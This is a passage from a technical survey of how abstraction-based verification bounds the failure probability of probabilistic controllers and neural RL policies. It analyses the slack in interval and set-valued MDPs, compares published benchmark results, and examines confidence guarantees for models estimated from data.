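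To distinguish the last two models, Gracia and Lahijanian split s₃ into two halves, which the system can reach only under the second and third ranges. The combined probability of the halves is therefore at most 2/5. The multi-interval MDP limits the probability of each half and of clusters that contain both halves and a neighbour, but not the combined probability of the two halves alone, so it allows them a total of 3/5. In the set-valued MDP, each disturbance range can lead to only one region at a time, so the total cannot exceed 2/5.

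This order provably holds in general. For fixed partitions of the states and the disturbances, a multi-interval MDP with any choice of clusters allows every distribution that the set-valued MDP allows. The set-valued MDP puts a disturbance range's full probability into a cluster if the range always leads there, and none if it cannot, whatever the adversary picks. Its distributions therefore satisfy every limit of the multi-interval MDP. The multi-interval MDP is at least as tight as the interval MDP, provided that each region is itself one of its clusters. The resulting bounds follow the same order, by induction over the steps.

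The tightest of the three is also easy to solve. For an upper bound on failure, the adversary chooses the most dangerous region under each disturbance range, and the program averages the failure bounds of these regions, weighted by the known probabilities of the ranges. Solving a multi-interval MDP generally requires solving a linear program (an optimization problem with linear constraints) for every state and action at every step.

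Even a set-valued MDP allows combinations of successors that the real system cannot produce. The adversary can pick the successor for disturbances in the first range as if the system were at the left edge of s₁, and the successor for disturbances in the second range as if it were at the right edge. The real system is at one point, which fixes the outcome for every disturbance. The games from the previous section keep this link between outcomes when they abstract a finite model, because player 1 picks a whole concrete state. Schmidt and colleagues compared games and interval MDPs built from the same partitions and found that the games mostly gave narrower probability ranges.

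### Enclosures that are too large

The slack from boxes can grow at every step, even in a deterministic system. Suppose a system has two state variables and each step rotates every state by 45 degrees around the centre, roughly as a swinging pendulum does when its angle and speed are in suitable units. A square with sides of length 1 becomes a diamond, and the smallest upright box around the diamond has sides of length √2 and an area of 2. In the next step, the verifier rotates this whole box, so the area doubles again. After 7 steps the box has 128 times the area of the set of states that the system can reach, and it eventually grows large enough to touch the failure set.

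An octagon with faces at 45-degree angles can represent the diamond exactly, so this motion causes no growth. For a turn of 22.5 degrees, the area of a square box grows by 71% per step and that of a regular octagon by 17%. Both shapes are *template polyhedra*, which the verifier builds by fixing a list of directions in advance and pushing a flat face in from each one until it touches the set. More directions allow a closer fit, but the result is always convex, so it fills in any dent in the set. If the equations of motion are nonlinear, Bacci and Parker's method also replaces them with linear pieces that have a margin of error, which enlarges the successor regions further.

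Their program has an optional shortcut that loosens the bounds further. If a new region lies inside one the program has already visited, the program can use the larger region instead. This keeps the model small, and it is sound because the larger region contains every state of the smaller one. But the adversary can then start from anywhere in the larger region.

The policy network's output must also be enclosed, and the resulting range of action probabilities can be wide even where the policy hardly varies. Bacci and Parker compute the highest and lowest score of each action over a region with mixed-integer linear programming, an optimization method in which some variables must be whole numbers. They then combine these separate extremes with the softmax function. Suppose there are two actions, both with the score *x*, and *x* runs from 0 to 2 within the region. The policy chooses each action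 with probability 0.5 everywhere, but combining a score of 2 for one action with a score of 0 for the other gives a range from 0.12 to 0.88.

With two actions, this problem is easy to avoid because the softmax probability depends only on the difference between the scores. That difference is a linear function of the network's outputs, so the same optimization method could bound it directly. In the example, the difference is always 0, so the method would give a probability of exactly 0.5. With more actions, each probability depends on several differences, and bounding the differences separately can again lose the relationships between them.

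### Boxes that count as failed

Suppose a box contains all gaps between the cars from −0.01 to 0.99 metres. Only 1% of its width lies in the failure set, but the abstract model gives the whole box a failure probability of 1. If the system enters this box with probability 0.1, the box adds 0.1 to the bound.

The whole 0.1 is slack if the 1% consists of points that an earlier enclosure added, because no concrete run fails there. If a concrete run can end in the 1%, the bound may be exact for the worst start state and too high only for the others.

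A cut at a gap of exactly 0 separates the safe part of this box from the failed part because the failure set has a flat edge parallel to the sides of the box. A round obstacle has no such edge. If a disc of radius 1 is centred on a corner of a grid of squares with sides of length 0.5, the squares it overlaps have a total area of 4, while the disc has an area of 3.14. Halving the width of the squares reduces the total to 3.75, and even finer squares reduce the excess further but never remove it.

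### Where to split

Refinement reduces most of these errors by giving the adversary fewer positions to choose from, narrowing the probability ranges and cutting safe parts off boxes that touch the failure set. The error from the shared *p* is an exception, because splitting states does not restore the link between them.

Bacci and Parker calculate the range of probabilities the policy gives each action in a region, and keep splitting the region until the widest range falls below a threshold. To choose a cut, the program samples 1,000 states from the region and computes the policy's probabilities there. It then selects the direction and position that best separate the states where an action is likely from those where it is unlikely. It does not cut slices thinner than a set minimum.

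This rule addresses only the slack that comes from the policy. If the computed ranges are already narrow, the program leaves a region whole, even if the region is so large that its successors overlap the failure set. The program can also waste effort splitting regions to reduce errors that come from the calculation. In the example with two equal scores, a threshold of 0.1 requires at least ten pieces, although the policy is the same in all of them.

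Tools for systems with random disturbances usually measure the error. *FAUST²* (2014) describes a program that starts with a few large regions, calculates a local error for each and splits those with the highest errors until the total error falls below a threshold set by the user. The resulting models are smaller than those from a uniform grid but usually take longer to compute. *StocHy* (2019) applies the same idea to interval MDPs. A region with a large local error or a wide probability range doesn't necessarily matter for the property being checked, since the system may rarely visit it. *Specification-Guided Verification and Abstraction Refinement of Mixed Monotone Stochastic Systems* (2019) therefore solves the abstract model after each round and splits only the regions with the greatest potential to reduce the uncertainty about that property.

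Selective splitting is necessary because uniform grids grow exponentially with the number of state variables. In Gracia and Lahijanian's model of room temperatures, the abstraction has 145 states for two rooms, 1,729 for three and 20,737 for four. Each number is a power of 12 plus one state for everything outside the safe region. Ten rooms on the same grid would need about 62 billion states. Halving the width of every cell multiplies the number of cells by 4 with two variables and by 1,024 with ten. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate (2013) regard this growth as an unavoidable result of partitioning, and in *Adaptive and Sequential Gridding Procedures* they proposed reducing it with a grid that adapts to the system's motion.

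A finer partition can also make a bound worse. The theorem of Kattenbelt and colleagues rules this out for their games but does not carry over to interval MDPs. In the example with six regions, suppose that failure is certain from s₃ and impossible from the others. Before s₃ is split in two, its probability in the interval MDP is at most 2/5. After the split, each half has an upper limit of 2/5, so the adversary can give the two halves 4/5 between them, which doubles the bound. In the set-valued MDP, the bound stays at 2/5.

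D'Argenio and colleagues found a similar effect with their timers. When they replaced the intervals 0 to 2 and 2 to 4 with 0 to 1, 1 to 3 and 3 to 4, the bound rose from 1/2 to 3/4, while the true value is 1/8. None of the new intervals is wider than the old ones, but the adversary can now use the middle interval as well as the top one. The 3/4 relies on both timers running out at exactly 3, which has probability zero, but with cuts at 1.1 and 3.1 the bound would still rise to 0.725 without such a tie. The new partition removes the old cut at 2, and they suspect that bounds would never get worse if refinement kept all existing cuts.

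### When the bounds converge

For some systems, the error shrinks to zero as the grid gets finer. *Approximate model checking of stochastic hybrid systems* (Abate, Katoen and colleagues, 2010) approximates a system with random motion by a finite Markov chain, and proves that the chain's probability of staying in a safe set converges to the true probability if the random transitions meet certain regularity conditions. A limit alone doesn't give the size of the error on a grid that the computer can handle. Esmaeil Zadeh Soudjani and Abate point out that some successful earlier schemes guaranteed only convergence, and they emphasize explicit error bounds.

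To derive a typical error bound, suppose the random next state has a probability density that changes by at most h·d at every point when the current state moves by a distance *d*. Let Λ be the volume of the safe set and δ the largest distance between two states in the same cell.

1. Two states in the same cell have densities that differ by at most h·δ at every point. Integrated over the safe set, the difference is at most h·Λ·δ.
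2. The probability of surviving the remaining steps lies between 0 and 1 everywhere. If the verifier lets one state stand for its whole cell, the survival probability therefore changes by at most h·Λ·δ in one step.
3. The errors of *k* steps add up to at most k·h·Λ·δ.

For a fixed horizon, this error tends to 0 as the cells shrink. The finite chain is not an over-approximation, so the verifier must add the error to the chain's failure probability to get a sound bound. Gracia and Lahijanian note that calculating the error separately makes the guarantees conservative, and that interval MDPs, which build the error into the model, are more accurate.

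The formula can require very fine grids. If h·Λ is 2 per metre, an error of at most 0.01 over 20 steps requires cells no more than 0.25 millimetres across. Covering a 10-metre line then takes 40,000 cells, and covering a 10-by-10-metre square takes more than 3 billion. The permitted cell size is also inversely proportional to the horizon, so the formula gives no useful bound for a system that runs forever.

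The cruise-control model has no such density, because each state has at most two possible successors. Shifting the start state slightly can change the probability of landing in a given cell from 0 to 1, so convergence has to be proved differently.

Suppose the next state and the action probabilities vary continuously with the present state, the start region is closed and bounded, and all regions in the abstract model shrink towards single points. Over a fixed number of steps, every abstract run then stays close to the concrete run with the same sequence of actions and has nearly the same probability. The bounds therefore converge to the true worst case, provided that counting runs that end exactly on the edge of the failure set as failures would not change it. If the worst concrete run ends with a gap of exactly 0, for example, it is still safe, but any enclosure that is even slightly too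 large also contains negative gaps, so the abstract model counts that run as a failure however small the regions are.

Bacci and Parker's refinement does not by itself guarantee the third condition, because it stops once the probability ranges are narrow, even if the regions are still large. Lowering the threshold usually makes the regions smaller, but those where the policy hardly varies can stay large at any threshold. For the timers, D'Argenio and colleagues conjecture that the error tends to 0 as the intervals shrink, but have not yet proved it.

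A refinement program may never reach a verdict, even if its bound is guaranteed to converge. If the true worst case is 0.04 and the threshold is 0.05, a converging bound must eventually fall below 0.05, and the program can stop. If the true worst case is exactly 0.05, the requirement holds, but the bound may approach 0.05 from above without reaching it. The program would then keep splitting until it ran out of time or memory.

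## How loose the bounds are in benchmark experiments

In most published experiments the true worst-case failure probability is unknown, so the slack, the gap between a bound and the true value, can't be measured directly. But two sound upper bounds on the same probability give a minimum for the slack in the looser one. If one calculation gives 0.6 and another gives 0.03 for the same policy and start region, the true value is at most 0.03, so the first bound is too high by at least 0.57.

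### Pendulum and cartpole

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC, their 2020 method, on two balancing tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard reinforcement learning environments. In the pendulum task, the policy pushes a pole left or right around a pivot at one end, and the state is the pole's angle and angular velocity. In the cartpole task, the pole stands on a cart that the policy moves left or right, so the state has four variables. In both tasks, the pole cannot recover once it tips beyond a certain angle. Each policy was a network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons and fewer than 9,000 adjustable numbers. Every action stuck with probability 0.2, and the horizon was 7 steps.

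The first abstraction of the pendulum had up to about 160,000 states, and 50 rounds of refinement raised this to about 225,000. The cartpole abstraction had up to about 75,000 states, although the cartpole has twice as many variables. Computation took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cartpole on a four-core PC.

The pendulum analysis gives each part of the start region its own bound. In one large part the bound is 0, so a policy that starts there cannot fail within 7 steps, even if every action sticks. Refinement lowered the bounds in many other parts and revealed more safe areas. For the cartpole, large sections of the start region have bounds close to 0.

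In this model, an upper bound "close to 0" can prove that failure is impossible. A single start state has at most 2⁷ = 128 patterns of faults, and the least likely one, in which every action sticks, has probability 0.2⁷, or 0.0000128. The true failure probability from any start state is therefore either 0 or at least 0.0000128, so it must be 0 if the bound is below 0.0000128.

The high bounds on the map are harder to interpret, because the pole may be impossible to keep upright there or the boxes may be too coarse. A lower bound could distinguish these explanations, but Bacci and Parker left lower bounds to future work. In his thesis, Bacci compared the abstraction with a brute-force list of all states to three decimal places. Producing the list took more than 5 hours beyond 6 steps. He compared only the numbers of states, so the looseness of the bounds remains unknown.

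### A bouncing ball with bounds of 0.63 and 0

The 2022 experiments are more revealing because Bacci and Parker verified the same tasks with several abstractions. The results are comparable only if the policy was the same each time. Bacci and Parker don't explicitly say that it was, but the only settings they list as varied are the start region and the details of the abstraction, and Bacci attributes the high bounds to the abstraction.

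In one task, a policy controls a paddle that can hit a bouncing ball. The policy fails if the ball stops bouncing, and each hit costs a little energy. The ball starts at a height between 5 and 9 with a velocity between −1 and 1. For this start region and a horizon of 20 steps, the four abstractions gave these results:

| Shape of regions | Merges contained regions? | Bound | Abstract states | Minutes |
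|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | yes | 0.63 | 7,796 | 30 |
| Boxes | no | 0.006 | 23,337 | 91 |
| Octagons | yes | 0.0 | 6,273 | 33 |
| Octagons | no | 0.0 | 16,837 | 111 |

The octagons prove that the ball cannot stop within 20 steps from any of these starts. The policy therefore never fails within the horizon, so the first abstraction's bound of 0.63 is entirely slack, as is the bound of 0.006.

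The merging comes from the *containment check*, an optional shortcut that replaces a new region with an earlier one that contains it. Without this check, the number of regions can double at every step when there are two actions, and pass a million after 20 steps.

Suppose the program has already visited a box with heights from 2 to 9, and a later step leads to heights from 6 to 7. Once the program merges the smaller region into the box, the adversary can continue from a height of 2. If the system can fail from there, the bound for the smaller region includes that risk. In the run that gave 0.63, the program merged regions 5,534 times and kept only 1,727 distinct ones. Bacci observed that a few big boxes contained most of the other regions. Refinement did not split these boxes because the policy's action probabilities hardly varied inside them.

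The size of the start region also mattered. With starting velocities limited to between −0.1 and 0, the boxes gave a bound of 0 in about a minute, even with merging. Twenty slices of that width would cover the larger start region. If the other slices behaved similarly, verifying all twenty one by one would give a bound of 0 in less time than the single run that gave 0.63.

### Cruise control from 0.62 to 0.031

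For the cruise-control policy, the bound of 0.031 is the lowest of twelve. All twelve cover 7 steps. Bacci and Parker varied the shape of the regions, the merging and the *spread threshold*, which is the widest range of probabilities that any action may have within a region before the program splits it. The run times, in minutes, stand in brackets:

| Shape | Threshold 0.5, merging | Threshold 0.5, no merging | Threshold 0.33, merging | Threshold 0.33, no merging |
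|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.62 (29) | 0.17 (64) | 0.084 (85) | 0.040 (176) |
| Octagons | 0.12 (30) | 0.12 (52) | 0.078 (60) | 0.031 (152) |
| Fitted template | 0.53 (34) | 0.16 (48) | 0.47 (70) | 0.038 (113) |

The true worst case is at most 0.031, so at least 95% of the bound of 0.62 is slack. The table cannot show how much of the 0.031 is also slack.

Without merging, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.33 cut the bound to about a quarter of its previous value for every shape, and the computation took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long. This is further evidence that all the runs used the same policy, because such a regular pattern would be surprising if each had used a separately trained one.

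A low threshold helps, but it guarantees less than Bacci claims. If no range is wider than the threshold φ, the range for a path of *k* steps can be as wide as 1 − (1 − φ)ᵏ, which is 0.94 for a threshold of 0.33 and 7 steps. Bacci argues that it is narrower than φᵏ. But suppose an action has a probability between 0.6 and 1 at every step, a range of width 0.4. The probability of taking it twice in a row then lies between 0.36 and 1, a range of width 0.64, while 0.4² is 0.16.

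The effect of merging depended on the shape. At a threshold of 0.5, it raised the bound for boxes from 0.17 to 0.62 but left the bound for octagons at 0.12. The fitted template did worst. At a threshold of 0.33, merging raised its bound from 0.038 to 0.47. Bacci had tilted the sides of the octagon to follow the line along which the policy switches between braking and accelerating, which reduced the number of pieces in one section of the state space from 334 to 25. But large pieces easily contain regions reached later, and with merging they act as what Bacci calls a "sink state" for the smaller regions around them. When a large piece touches the failure set, its high failure probability spreads back to every region that leads into it.

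Merging can still be worthwhile if the time it saves is used to run with a lower threshold. With octagons, a threshold of 0.33 with merging gave 0.078 in 60 minutes, while a threshold of 0.5 without merging gave 0.12 in 52 minutes.

### Where the horizons come from

Computing limits determined the horizons of 6, 7 and 20 steps, and a real task may need far more steps. The clearest case is the inverted pendulum in the 2022 experiments, where the policy can push left, push right or do nothing. Bacci stopped every run after three hours. Boxes with a threshold of 0.5 gave a bound of 0.057 over 6 steps after about 70 minutes. The program ran out of time at 7 steps, and with octagons it did so even at 6.

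With three actions, each further step can triple the number of regions, so adding a step to a 70-minute run could take it past three hours. The regions here were so small that merging them did not change the bound or usefully change the run time. For cruise control, the run with boxes and no merging at a threshold of 0.33 finished four minutes before the limit, so an eighth step would almost certainly have exceeded it. The ball allows 20 steps, presumably because both actions have the same effect whenever the ball is out of the paddle's reach, so the regions rarely branch.

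The 2022 method also takes longer per region than MOSAIC, by orders of magnitude in Bacci's estimate, because it solves optimization problems to enclose the network's output. The largest abstract model in the 2022 experiments has 24,184 states, about a ninth as many as MOSAIC's largest.

### Upper bounds do not rank policies

A policy with a higher bound on its failure probability can still be the safer one. Suppose an engineer is choosing between two cruise-control policies, and the verifier gives a bound of 0.62 for policy X and 0.10 for policy Y. X could be the policy in the table above, whose failure probability is at most 0.031, while Y could actually fail with probability 0.10 from some initial state.

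The comparison can be unfair even with identical settings, because the same abstraction can suit one policy better than another. Suppose policy X produces the earlier model with the merged states a₁ and a₂, where the two-step bound is 0.19 and the true worst case is 0.1. Under policy Y, the system also moves from a₁ to a₂ but fails with probability 0.08 at each step in either state. Its failure probability over two steps is 1 − 0.92², or about 0.154. The bound is the same, because merging two states that behave alike loses nothing. Y therefore has the lower bound, although its true worst-case failure probability is about one and a half times that of X.

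Choosing the policy with the lowest bound thus partly selects for policies that are easy to abstract. This may be reasonable, since a provable guarantee is valuable in itself, but the chosen policy may not be the one that fails least. Showing that policy X is safer than policy Y requires an upper bound on X's failure probability that is below a lower bound on Y's. The min-min value is often too low to serve as that lower bound.

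### Estimates from below

Simulation usually gives a more useful figure for the lower side. Each run starts the concrete model in the same state *s* from the start region, draws actions with the policy's probabilities, and records whether the system fails within *k* steps. The share of runs that fail estimates p(s, k), which cannot exceed the worst case over the start region. Apart from sampling error, the true worst case therefore lies between the simulated figure and the verifier's bound, so the bound is too high by at most the difference between them.

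For cruise control, the lower figure can be computed without sampling. Enumerating the 128 action sequences from a start state gives its exact failure probability, so 10,000 start states require 1.28 million sequences. This takes much less time than the 152 minutes needed to compute the upper bound of 0.031. If the worst of these start states failed with probability 0.025, the true worst case would lie between 0.025 and 0.031, so the slack would be at most 0.006. With 20 steps, there are about a million sequences per start state, and sampling takes less computation than enumeration.

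A wide gap between the bound and the highest failure probability found, such as 0.031 against 0.001, may mean that the abstraction is loose or that the search missed the dangerous start states. Random starts are poor at finding small dangerous areas. If the dangerous states make up 0.01% of the region, 1,000 random starts miss all of them with a probability of about 0.9. A better search begins where the verifier's bound is highest and then shifts the start state in whatever direction raises the failure probability. In the cruise-control task, the obvious place to look is where the distance between the cars is shortest and the closing speed is highest.

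Simulation also cannot prove that the true probability of failure is 0. For the bouncing ball, every simulated run would succeed, but an engineer who had only the boxes with merging would know only that the probability lies between 0 and 0.63. Of the abstractions tested, only the octagons give a bound tight enough to show that it is 0.

### Bounds and simulations side by side

Gracia and Lahijanian published both a simulated success rate and a proved bound for each of their experiments. They picked 100 regions at random, simulated 1,000 runs from a start state in each, and compared the average success rate with the average proved bound over the same regions. This avoids comparing an average with a worst case over all starts. Their controllers are look-up tables that assign an action to each region, not neural networks.

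Only the room-temperature experiment verifies one fixed controller throughout. The controller should keep every room within a safe temperature range for 15 steps. Expressed as failure probabilities, the averages are:

| Rooms | Upper bound, interval MDP | Upper bound, set-valued MDP | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.000 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| 4 | 0.143 | 0.025 | 0.000 |

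A simulated figure of 0.000 means fewer than 50 failures in 100,000 runs. With four rooms, the interval MDP's bound is therefore more than 280 times the simulated failure rate, and the set-valued MDP's bound is at least 50 times that rate. The slack grows with the number of rooms, but much faster for the interval MDP. Gracia and Lahijanian also computed lower bounds on the failure probability, which are 0.000 in every row. With four rooms, the interval MDP alone therefore places the failure probability between 0 and 0.143, and the simulations indicate that it is near 0.

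In two other experiments, a simple model of a wheeled vehicle has to reach a target area without entering a forbidden one. Here the program also designs the controller, by choosing the actions with the highest guaranteed probability of success in the abstract model. Different abstractions therefore produce different controllers. In the harder version, the vehicle has a position and a heading, and random friction disturbs its motion. Each abstraction has 27,001 states, and the number of ranges into which the program divides the disturbance varies:

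| Abstraction | Disturbance ranges | Guaranteed success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval MDP | 37 | 0.048 | 0.866 |
| Interval MDP | 101 | 0.479 | 0.880 |
| Set-valued MDP | 37 | 0.411 | 0.913 |
| Set-valued MDP | 101 | 0.707 | 0.909 |

For the interval MDP, the finer division raised the guarantee tenfold, while the simulated success rate hardly changed. In the table, the interval MDP with 101 ranges has a higher guarantee than the set-valued MDP with 37, but its controller succeeded less often in simulation. Chance in the choice of start regions is a less likely explanation for this than it would be for a single pair of results, because all three interval MDPs that Gracia and Lahijanian tested led to simulated success rates between 0.866 and 0.880, and all three set-valued MDPs led to rates between 0.909 and 0.913.

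Even the best upper bound on failure probability in the table, 0.293, is well above the simulated rate of 0.091. Failure here includes never reaching the target. In the easier version, which has only two state variables, the same kind of abstraction gives bounds of 0.077 with 901 states and 0.016 with 5,626, while about 0.001 of the simulated runs fail.

A finer grid did not always narrow the gap between the bounds. In the easier version, the average gap between the interval MDP's upper and lower bounds was 0.064 with both 2,026 and 3,601 states, and fell to 0.048 with 5,626 states. The first two grids have 45 and 60 cells along each side, so the finer one does not keep all the cell boundaries of the coarser one.

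Computing time again limited the experiments. With 37 disturbance ranges, finding a controller for the harder vehicle took 348 minutes with the multi-interval MDP and about 11 minutes with the set-valued MDP, which also gave the better guarantee. With 65 and 101 ranges, the multi-interval MDP exceeded the six-hour limit.

### Policies trained to suit the abstraction

The methods so far take a finished policy and look for an abstraction that fits it. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the continuous state space into finitely many *decision units* first, then trains the neural network on these units rather than on exact states. The network assigns one set of action probabilities to each unit, so the verifier can obtain them by running the network once, without solving an optimization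 problem to enclose the output in an interval.

This removes the slack caused by ranges of action probabilities. The abstract model becomes an ordinary MDP, and the remaining slack comes from the movement of regions through the environment. The program also reuses abstract states based on the units, so their number grows more slowly. Yang and colleagues report tighter upper bounds over longer horizons than the state-of-the-art method, with less effort.

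Such a comparison can involve two different policies, one trained on exact states and one trained on units. A lower bound may then reflect a tighter analysis, a policy that fails less often, or both. Simulating both policies from the same start states would help to separate these effects. A policy trained on units also cannot react to differences within a unit. If a unit contains one state that requires braking and another that requires accelerating, the policy has to treat them alike. Finally, the guarantee applies only if the deployed program also looks up the unit before it runs the network. A program that feeds the exact state into the network runs a different policy from the one the verifier analyzed.

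### The size of the verified systems

The systems in the experiments of Bacci and Parker and of Gracia and Lahijanian have at most four state variables, while a robot arm with six joints has twelve, an angle and a speed for each joint. MOSAIC's largest abstraction has about 225,000 states and covers 7 steps of a pendulum with two state variables. The experiments with set-valued MDPs reach four variables with 20,737 states, and the guarantees for the vehicle have no fixed horizon, but the controllers in these experiments are lookup tables. For neural policies, the longest horizon in the 2020 and 2022 experiments is 20 steps, in the ball task, which has two state variables and two actions.

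## Guarantees from models estimated from data

The methods so far take every probability in the concrete model as known. Bacci and Parker, for example, use 0.2 as the probability that an action sticks. An engineer with a real motor has to estimate this probability from trials. If an action sticks in 200 of 1,000 trials, the true probability is likely near 0.2, but it could be 0.18 or 0.23. A bound computed with 0.2 may then be too low.

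The usual remedy is to replace each measured frequency with an interval and solve the interval MDP as before. The soundness proof still works if every interval contains the true probability. Unlucky data can produce an interval that excludes it, so the final claim is that, with confidence 1 − α over the data, the failure probability is at most β. Computer scientists call such a claim *probably approximately correct*, or PAC.

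### Confidence is not the probability of being safe

β is the claimed bound on the probability that the running system fails, while α limits the probability that the collected data lead to a β that is too low. Suppose 1,000 teams each collect their own data about the same policy and compute a bound with α = 0.01. On average, at most 10 of them get a bound below the true failure probability. Once a team has its data, its β and the policy's failure probability are both fixed, so its claim is either true or false.

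A policy approved with 99% confidence can therefore be much less than 99% likely to be safe. Suppose a company tests 1,000 policies against a limit of β = 0.05, and only 10 of them meet it. The test wrongly approves each of the other 990 with probability at most 0.01, so it may approve about 10 of them. If it also approves the 10 that meet the limit, about half of the approved policies exceed it. To calculate the probability that an approved policy is safe, the company would need to know how common safe policies are among those it tests.

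A very small β is of little use without a small α. If a team collects data, obtains approval and runs the policy once, the probability that the policy is approved and then fails is at most α + β. With β at one in a million and α at 0.01, almost all of this bound comes from α, the possibility of unlucky data.

### From one interval to a whole model

Hoeffding's inequality gives the simplest interval. If a transition occurs in a fraction *f* of N independent samples, its true probability is within √(ln(2/δ)/(2N)) of *f* with probability at least 1 − δ. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the half-width is √(5.30/2,000), or 0.0515.

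A model with 100 unknown transition probabilities needs 100 such intervals. If each misses its true value with probability 0.01, a data set contains one wrong interval on average. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one wrong interval is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63. The verifier can instead give each interval an error rate of 0.01/100 = 0.0001. By the *union bound*, the probability that at least one interval is wrong is then at most the sum of the individual error rates, 0.01, whether or not the errors are independent. The half-width of each interval becomes √(9.90/2,000), or 0.0704.

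The intervals widen only moderately because the error rate is inside a logarithm. A million transitions at α = 0.01 would give ±0.098, and so would 100 transitions at an α of one in a million. Increasing precision takes many more samples than increasing confidence. Halving the width takes four times as many samples, and ±0.001 for 100 transitions would take almost 5 million samples of each.

Over several steps, the widths add up. Suppose that in each of 100 abstract states, the system either fails in the next step or moves to a known next state, and that it failed in 10 of 1,000 samples from every state. The failure bounds are then:

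| Steps | Frequency 0.01 taken as exact | Hoeffding, each interval at 99% | Hoeffding, all intervals at 99% | Binomial, all intervals at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.44 |

Only the last two columns hold with 99% confidence for the whole model. That confidence doesn't fall as the horizon grows, because if all 100 intervals contain their true values, the soundness proof covers any number of steps.

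The last column uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard interval computed directly from the binomial distribution of the count. Hoeffding's interval has the same width at every frequency, even though the measured frequency of a rare event varies much less between data sets than that of a common one. In safety problems, the important transitions are usually rare, so the choice of interval can matter more than the union bound.

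An engineer who cares about only one start state and one horizon does not need a model. With 1,000 complete runs of 7 steps, Hoeffding's inequality gives p(s, 7) to within ±0.0515 at 99% confidence. A model gives looser bounds, but it is useful when the engineer needs guarantees for many start states or horizons, or also wants to design the controller.

### Abstractions from noise samples

*Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) estimates an entire abstraction from one set of samples. The system's next state is a known linear function of its present state and the control input, plus random noise of unknown distribution, such as the effect of turbulence on a drone. The method designs a controller and gives a lower bound on the probability that the controlled system reaches a goal without hitting an obstacle.

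1. The program divides the state space into regions and picks a target point for each, normally its centre.
2. An abstract action means "steer to this target". The program allows it in a region only if, from every state there, some permitted control input would bring the system exactly to the target in the absence of noise.
3. With noise, the next state is the target plus the noise, wherever in the region the system started. All states in the region therefore have the same transition probabilities, and merging them causes no slack.
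4. The program adds each of the N noise samples to the target and counts how many results land in each region. The same samples serve for every target.
5. It turns the counts into intervals and finds the controller with the highest guaranteed probability of success. If this is too low, the program collects more samples and repeats the calculation.

Badings and colleagues compute the intervals with the *scenario approach*, a theory of optimization in which random samples supply the constraints. The method considers copies of a region scaled up or down around its centre. One copy just encloses the samples that landed in the region, and a larger one also reaches the nearest sample outside. The true region lies between these two copies. The theory bounds the probability of landing in each copy without knowledge of the noise distribution, and the final formula needs only the number of samples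 that landed in the region.

The scenario approach uses the Clopper–Pearson formula with the error rate δ divided by the number of samples N, so its intervals are wider than they need to be. For probabilities near 0 and 1, they are still much narrower than Hoeffding's. If none of 1,000 samples lands in a region and δ is 0.0001, the upper bound on the probability of landing there is 0.070 with Hoeffding, 0.017 with the scenario approach and 0.010 with Clopper–Pearson.

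One experiment is a satellite docking problem with six state variables and 158,125 regions. The regular grid reduces the number of distinct transition probabilities to about 6.4 million, so for an overall confidence of 95%, each interval can have an error rate of at most 7.86 × 10⁻⁹. With 3,200 noise samples, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.56, and the simulated probability was 0.74.

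In their drone experiment, Badings and colleagues compared intervals with raw frequencies. The drone had to reach its goal within 64 steps in strong turbulence with a probability of at least 0.75. With 3,200 or more samples, the interval MDP guaranteed this, and the controller did at least as well as its guarantee in simulation. The controller from an ordinary MDP, which treated the measured frequencies as exact, succeeded much less often in 10,000 simulated runs than the MDP had predicted. Such errors don't average out, because the search for the best controller favours actions that happen to look better in the data than they are.

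The drone's guarantee gives no useful confidence for the model as a whole. Each interval has an error rate of 0.01, and with 25,515 regions the union bound on the total error is far more than 1. *Sampling-Based Robust Control of Autonomous Systems with Non-Gaussian Noise* (Badings, Abate and colleagues, 2021), the conference version of the work, uses the same error rate but states confidence only for single transitions. The simulations are therefore the main evidence that the drone's guarantee holds.

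The treatment of empty regions is a more serious problem for safety. If no sample lands in a region, the program sets the probability of going there to zero, although the theorem allows up to about 0.004 with 3,200 samples and an error rate of 0.01. Suppose a gust throws the drone into an obstacle once in 10,000 steps. With probability 0.73, no such gust is among the 3,200 samples, and the abstract model then treats the crash as impossible. These gusts would cause at most about 0.6% of 64-step flights to fail, which hardly affects a guarantee of 0.75 but would invalidate a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights crash.

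The repetition in step 5 also lowers the guaranteed confidence. The theorem covers a single round with a fixed number of samples, but the drone experiment runs up to ten rounds, doubling the number of samples from 25 to at most 12,800. A program that stops at the first success can wrongly succeed in any of them, so each round should use only a tenth of α.

### Intervals that follow the data

*Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) assumes a finite MDP and knowledge of which transitions are possible. It learns the transition probabilities from runs and doesn't require equations of motion.

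1. Every uncertain transition starts with an interval that allows almost anything, from 0.0001 to 0.9999.
2. The program explores with the policy that would be best if all uncertain probabilities took their most favourable values. This concentrates the data on transitions that matter for the task.
3. The program updates the intervals from the new counts.
4. It computes the policy with the best guaranteed result. The user can stop here or continue from step 2.

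Step 3 can use Hoeffding's inequality, but the printed formula divides the interval's half-width by the number of transitions, whereas the union bound requires dividing the error rate by that number. For 100 transitions with 1,000 samples each, the printed formula gives ±0.0005 instead of ±0.0704. The claimed confidence does not hold for intervals that narrow, whether or not the published software contains the same error.

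The other option, *linearly updating intervals*, treats each end of the old interval as if it came from *n* earlier samples. If the transition then occurs *k* times in *N* new samples, the new end is (*n* × old end + *k*)/(*n* + *N*). In the experiments, *n* starts at 10 if the new data agree with the old interval and at 5 if they conflict with it, so conflicting data get more weight.

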